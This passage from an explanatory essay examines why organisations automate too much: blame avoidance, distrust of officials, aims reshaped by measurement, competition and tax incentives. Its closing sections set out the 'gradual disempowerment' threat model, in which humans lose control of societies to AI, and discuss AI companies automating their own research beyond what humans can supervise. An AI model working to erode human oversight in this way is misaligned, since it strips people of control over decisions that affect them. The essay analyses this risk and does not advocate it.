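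The organisation may not even need the machine to take the blame, since its operator can serve as a moral crumple zone.

### Rules as protection against officials

The historian Theodore Porter offers a more respectable explanation for the appeal of objectivity. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that officials and experts often adopt strict numerical rules because other people distrust their discretion, though most would have preferred to keep it. His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) illustrates this with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways.

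Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Members of Congress were eager to win projects for their own districts and did not check the calculations closely. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise the project. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes an observer who counted the act among the "heroic efforts" of Congress to control "its own bad habits".

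The rule was simple but left plenty to argue about, including the interest rate at which engineers discounted future benefits. The choice of rate could decide whether a project passed. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. At 3 per cent, the benefits are worth $12.9 million today, which is 1.29 times the cost, so the dam passes. At 5 per cent, they are worth only $9.1 million, so it fails.

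Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competing with public dams and canals, made the US Army Corps of Engineers explain its interest rates, its freight forecasts and much else. The Corps had worse trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to dam the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to decide which agency got the project, but the two calculated benefits by different methods and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. The government then moved towards uniform methods and recruited economists to apply them.

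Wiener feared that an official would pick a device that nobody could question. Nearly the opposite happened to the engineers, who had to spell out their calculations because powerful people kept questioning them. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, describes the result as public rationality in a "highly impersonal form".

American accountants lost their discretion in a similar way. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead investors and that accounting is an art of interpretation. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The regulators largely won. Porter concludes that a profession known only for calculating is fairly weak, since stronger professions are allowed to say what the numbers don't show.

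*In Numbers We Trust*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Victorian accountants and actuaries in Britain fended off standard methods by urging the government to rely on their skill. One of their main arguments was that too much openness would alarm the public unnecessarily, even though insurance had already produced serious scandals. The reviewer, Jerome Ravetz, thinks this private and paternalistic style of regulation survived in Britain. He blames the "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to keep a database of affected herds.

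Fixed rules can protect experts and the public from each other. In their interview in *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter discuss a welfare system in which a few officials give out money according to their own sense of need. The officials may help people whose suffering is close to them, while applicants they see as different will do badly, even if the officials mean no harm. Porter says that following the rules "enforces a kind of equality". He would still let professional discretion temper the rules, because rule-makers can't foresee every situation.

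If Porter is right, automation will tend to spread where officials are too weak to resist it, whether or not the formula is good. The case that statistical formulas predict better than clinicians has been strong since the 1950s, yet doctors and judges still make most of their own decisions. Robodebt used a much worse formula, but it replaced the judgement of Australia's compliance officers.

### When judgement comes to mean calculation

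An organisation can also automate too much because its members come to believe that the part a machine can do is the whole task. Weizenbaum thought this had happened to much of American intellectual life. To automate a decision, somebody has to state it as a procedure, and the programmer leaves out whatever nobody can state. If the program works reasonably well, people start to describe the original task in the program's terms. They describe a therapist, for example, as someone who processes information according to rules. If that is all a therapist does, the program lacks nothing essential, and objecting to it looks like mere sentiment.

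Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a therapist, mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, who had written a similar program, suggested that a computer system might one day handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was astonished, and concluded that a psychiatrist could think this only if he already saw himself as an information processor. If Weizenbaum was right, some psychiatrists had come to see their work as information processing well before a machine could do it.

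Weizenbaum also argued that banks and government departments might have coped with the growing paperwork after the Second World War by changing, though many people believed the computer had arrived just in time to save them. Without computers, he suggested, the United States might have removed much of the need for its welfare bureaucracy, for example by introducing a negative income tax, which pays anyone whose income falls below a set level. Computers instead allowed the old system to grow, and eventually nobody could run it without them.

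The point about missed alternatives is good, but a negative income tax is an odd example for a defender of judgement to use, because it would replace the caseworker's assessment with a simple calculation.

In his review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum had reported that McCarthy once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". McCarthy stood by this answer if the question was what we could eventually tell a computer, particularly if one person could reliably teach the knowledge to another. He also found the idea of forbidding "obscene" research frightening. He warned that a moral rule that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by the authorities or by a political movement.

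McCarthy's condition about teaching is a serious challenge, because if a judge can't teach a colleague what she notices about defendants, a court has no good way to tell insight from prejudice. The studies of bail suggest that what judges notice is often not insight and does harm. McCarthy was also right that Weizenbaum's rule would be hard to administer fairly. But he was mainly answering a claim about what computers can do. A court could agree with him entirely and still install a program that leaves out most of what its judges know, then forget that anything is missing. And a judge who puts a mother's children before a missed court date is taking a position, for which someone can hold her responsible, rather than using special knowledge.

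### Reverse adaptation

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) called this kind of change "reverse adaptation", meaning "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In ordinary tool use, people have an aim, choose a tool, use it, and judge the result by the original aim. Winner thought that large technical systems seldom work like this, and that reverse adaptation often happens instead, because hardly anyone takes part in the whole process. Customers see only the finished product, and employees work on one stage of it.

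People who have to be fast and efficient all day at work can begin to apply the same standards elsewhere. Winner's example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which treated a book as information to absorb at so much per minute, although a slow reader may stop to think. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Mars Hill Audio quotes in introducing Winner's book, likewise complained that know-how "takes on an ultimate value".

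It can also happen in an organisation whose members keep their own values. They assume that everyone already knows the aim, so they meet to discuss how to reach it. To compare methods they need a measurement, which covers only some results, and staff then work towards those. In the loan example, a bank may want sound small businesses in its town but train its computer on repayment within a year, because it has those figures. Five years later, the managers report a rise in repayment as a success. Nobody decided to stop supporting the town's businesses, but the reports don't mention those that could not get a loan, such as a bakery.

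Winner's historical example is the standardised test. American colleges relied on examinations that a computer marked from pencilled squares, though it could not mark essays. Many pupils spent much of their last school year practising for these examinations. By the 1970s teachers were worried that writing was getting worse, and an official of the testing organisation passed on their warning that schools would not value writing if the test did not require it. The College Board, which ran the test, had not intended to discourage writing.

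In 2005 the College Board added a compulsory essay to the SAT, its main admissions test, which shows that an institution can notice what machine marking leaves out. People marked the essay, but they had to work quickly. Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that he could usually guess the grades of the published samples from their length, so pupils had a reason to write at length whether or not they wrote well. The College Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021. Hurried marking by people had also distorted the test's aim, which suggests that the problem comes more from measuring many pupils cheaply than from using a computer.

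Michael noticed something similar in 1962. American planners were using computers to study how the country might survive a nuclear attack, and concentrated on what a computer could process. They gave less attention to how survivors would behave and organise themselves, because these questions were hard to handle statistically. He thought the planners' curves and displays gave leaders a false sense of security. He also feared that planners would come to prefer social goals they could state for people in the mass.

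Adjusting an aim to a measurement is sometimes an improvement. A hospital that starts counting infections may discover that it had never really pursued cleanliness, and a judge who has to state her aim lets others criticise it. Winner's account is hard to test because testing it requires a record of what people wanted before the machine arrived, and they may not have agreed about that. He accepted research showing that markets strongly influence which inventions appear, and claimed only that economic forces may not be overwhelmingly decisive.

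### "Your competition will"

The electrical company official whom Michael quoted gave a simpler reason for automating: "If you don't, your competition will." Believing that his rivals would automate was reason enough to do the same, even if he had nothing against his employees and understood his own aims.

Suppose two insurers each earn $10 million a year while doctors properly review every refusal. If one drops the reviews and cuts its prices, it earns $12 million and the other earns $4 million. If both do this, each earns $7 million, because the savings go to customers as lower prices and the extra mistakes lead to lawsuits. Each insurer earns more by dropping the reviews, whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn $7 million instead of $10 million. The race for speed among trading firms has much the same structure.

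Competition often works well. If the machine refused claims as accurately as the doctors did, customers would get cheaper insurance and have no reason to complain. Competition works less well when the harm is delayed or falls on people who can't easily take their business elsewhere.

The tax system can also encourage firms to automate too much. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and, after a reform in 2017, taxed equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. If a person would do a job for $100 before tax and a machine would do it for $110, taxes of 25 and 5 per cent raise the cost of the person to $125 and of the machine to $115.50. The firm buys the machine even though it uses up more resources, and a rival that kept its staff would have higher costs.

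Michael explained why firms would find it hard to turn back. The damage would first appear in particular places, and often as a lack of hiring, so nobody would recognise a national problem until the equipment was already running. A firm would then have to remove the machines and rebuild the old way of working. Few would do that without knowing whether their competitors were in the same trouble and would turn back too.

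He rejected a moratorium because it would have stopped most new technology, since so much of science and industry had come to depend on computers. He expected little from regulators, who had seldom used their powers vigorously, or from the trade unions, which automation was weakening. Companies might in theory agree to hold back, but he pointed out that this would break the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to collude.

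Governments have rivals too, and Michael thought computers would make it harder for citizens to object to what governments did. A government would hold information that nobody else could afford to collect, and would analyse it with programs whose assumptions few people knew. Publishing everything would only partly help, because even if opposition parties had the same data and their own computers, most voters could not tell which of two programs was better. Michael expected one side in public arguments to cite facts from the computer and the other to call the policy immoral, with neither persuading the other. But he thought statistical forecasts might encourage governments to plan further ahead than the next budget, because such forecasts need long periods to work out.

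He was too pessimistic in places. Journalists, academics and campaigners now analyse public data on ordinary laptops, and in 2017 Peter Whiteford understood what was wrong with Robodebt. But he had no power to stop the scheme, which went on for two more years.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most organisations that automate too much probably do so for several of these reasons at once. Automating for any of them saves money, so a falling wage bill doesn't show which reasons apply. Making a machine's owner pay for its errors wouldn't reveal much either, because it would raise the cost of automation and so discourage it whatever the reason. A more useful test would change one factor and leave costs almost unchanged.

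| Possible reason | Where automation would go furthest | A revealing test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blame | Unpopular decisions, such as refusals | Print the name of the manager who chose the rule on every letter |
| Public distrust of officials | Work whose officials have least power to resist | Publish the rule and see whether critics use it |
| Aims that have changed to suit the machine | Whatever is easiest to measure | Offer a better measure free of charge |
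| Competition | Whatever rivals have already automated | Impose the same limit on all rivals |

Putting a name on a letter takes almost no effort, so if managers withdrew a scoring program as soon as their names had to appear, they had probably been using it to avoid responsibility. If the bank turned down free figures on how its town's businesses were doing, or accepted them and carried on as before, its aim had probably changed. If insurers lobbied for a law requiring all of them to review refusals, they had probably wanted to keep the reviews all along.

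Comparing organisations would also help. The department that ran Robodebt had no competitors, so competition can't be necessary, although a minister's promise to save money may create similar pressure. High-frequency trading firms compete over millionths of a second, with hardly anybody to blame and a clear idea of what they want, so competition alone seems to be enough. Cigna's PxDx is harder to classify. Cigna had rivals and wanted to cut costs, but it also kept a doctor's signature on refusals that no doctor had read, partly because many states required one. Evidence of what its managers said to one another would be more useful here than another measurement of how many seconds each case took.

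### Gradual disempowerment or normal technology

Two works from 2025 disagree about where competition will lead as AI systems improve. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any machine rebelling. Economies and governments have served human needs partly because they depended on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its voters, much as some oil-rich states have little reason to please theirs.

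Each step towards automation looks sensible to whoever takes it. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that takes longer to deliberate falls behind those of other countries. The losses of human influence also reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can influence both the law and public opinion. Eventually people might still own shares and cast votes, but with little effect. Automation would then have displaced human judgement across a whole society, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could be irreversible.

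One objection is that obedient AI systems would help people to resist. A voter could ask hers which policies would protect her, and shareholders could tell theirs to keep the company useful to human beings. That seems plausible if obedient machines are widely available, and it makes the worst outcome less likely. But the two insurers in the example above already knew exactly what was happening, and neither could afford to stop alone.

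Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that events will move so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption is usually the slowest, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production around small electric motors instead of one steam engine. Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of setting tasks for AI systems and supervising them.

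They also think that firms have good reasons to keep control, since a dangerous product is bad for business. The history of self-driving cars gives this some support. Uber sold its self-driving division after the death in Tempe. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis about a year after one had dragged a pedestrian along the road and California had suspended its permit. Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, still runs its robotaxis.

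Whether a firm keeps human supervision depends largely on who pays for accidents. Suppose supervision costs a firm 2 per cent of its revenue each year, and without it the firm would cause one disaster every 20 years on average, with damage equal to half a year's revenue. The expected damage is 2.5 per cent of revenue a year, so supervision pays for itself. If the firm has to pay for only half the damage, its expected loss falls to 1.25 per cent and it saves money by dismissing the supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is therefore more justified in industries where blame is easy to trace, such as self-driving cars, than in health insurance, where few patients appeal.

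They may also be right about the pace of adoption but wrong about control. An organisation can take 30 years to automate and still lose, in the last ten, everyone who knew how to do the work without the machine. Slow change gives people more time to notice this, as long as somebody is looking, and makes it much easier for one industry to learn from another's mistakes before repeating them.

### Automating AI research

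Companies that build AI face fewer obstacles to adopting it than hospitals or factories do. Their staff are experts, most of their work is on computers, and no regulator has to approve an experiment. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

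The figure needs caution because Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model's ratings may understate how much a researcher contributed by choosing the problem, or count as leading what a person would call carrying out. Anthropic also had an interest in a high figure, since it sells the model and was arguing that AI was advancing dangerously fast. But a constant bias would not easily produce so steep a rise from February to August. The rise can't continue at that rate for long, because going from 1 to 26 per cent took nearly five doublings, and two more would take the figure past 100.

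The figure is evidence against a general expectation of slow adoption, but only where adoption should be quickest, so it is little help in predicting how soon a court or a bank will change. It matters more to the argument about control, because researchers who have stopped leading a project may find it hard to judge the next model it produces. If faster research also produces better models, a company that keeps its people in charge of every project will know that it will fall behind one that doesn't.

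Some of the people running these companies now say as much. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

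Firms driven by competition should behave roughly this way. Each will make a small sacrifice alone, but will call for a large one only if everyone makes it together. A sceptic could reply that leading companies also benefit when everybody slows down, because their rivals then have less chance to catch up. Both could be true, and one test would be to offer the companies a binding limit that hurt the leaders most. Any private agreement to slow down would also face Michael's 1962 objection, since competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The companies would probably need a government to permit the agreement or impose one.
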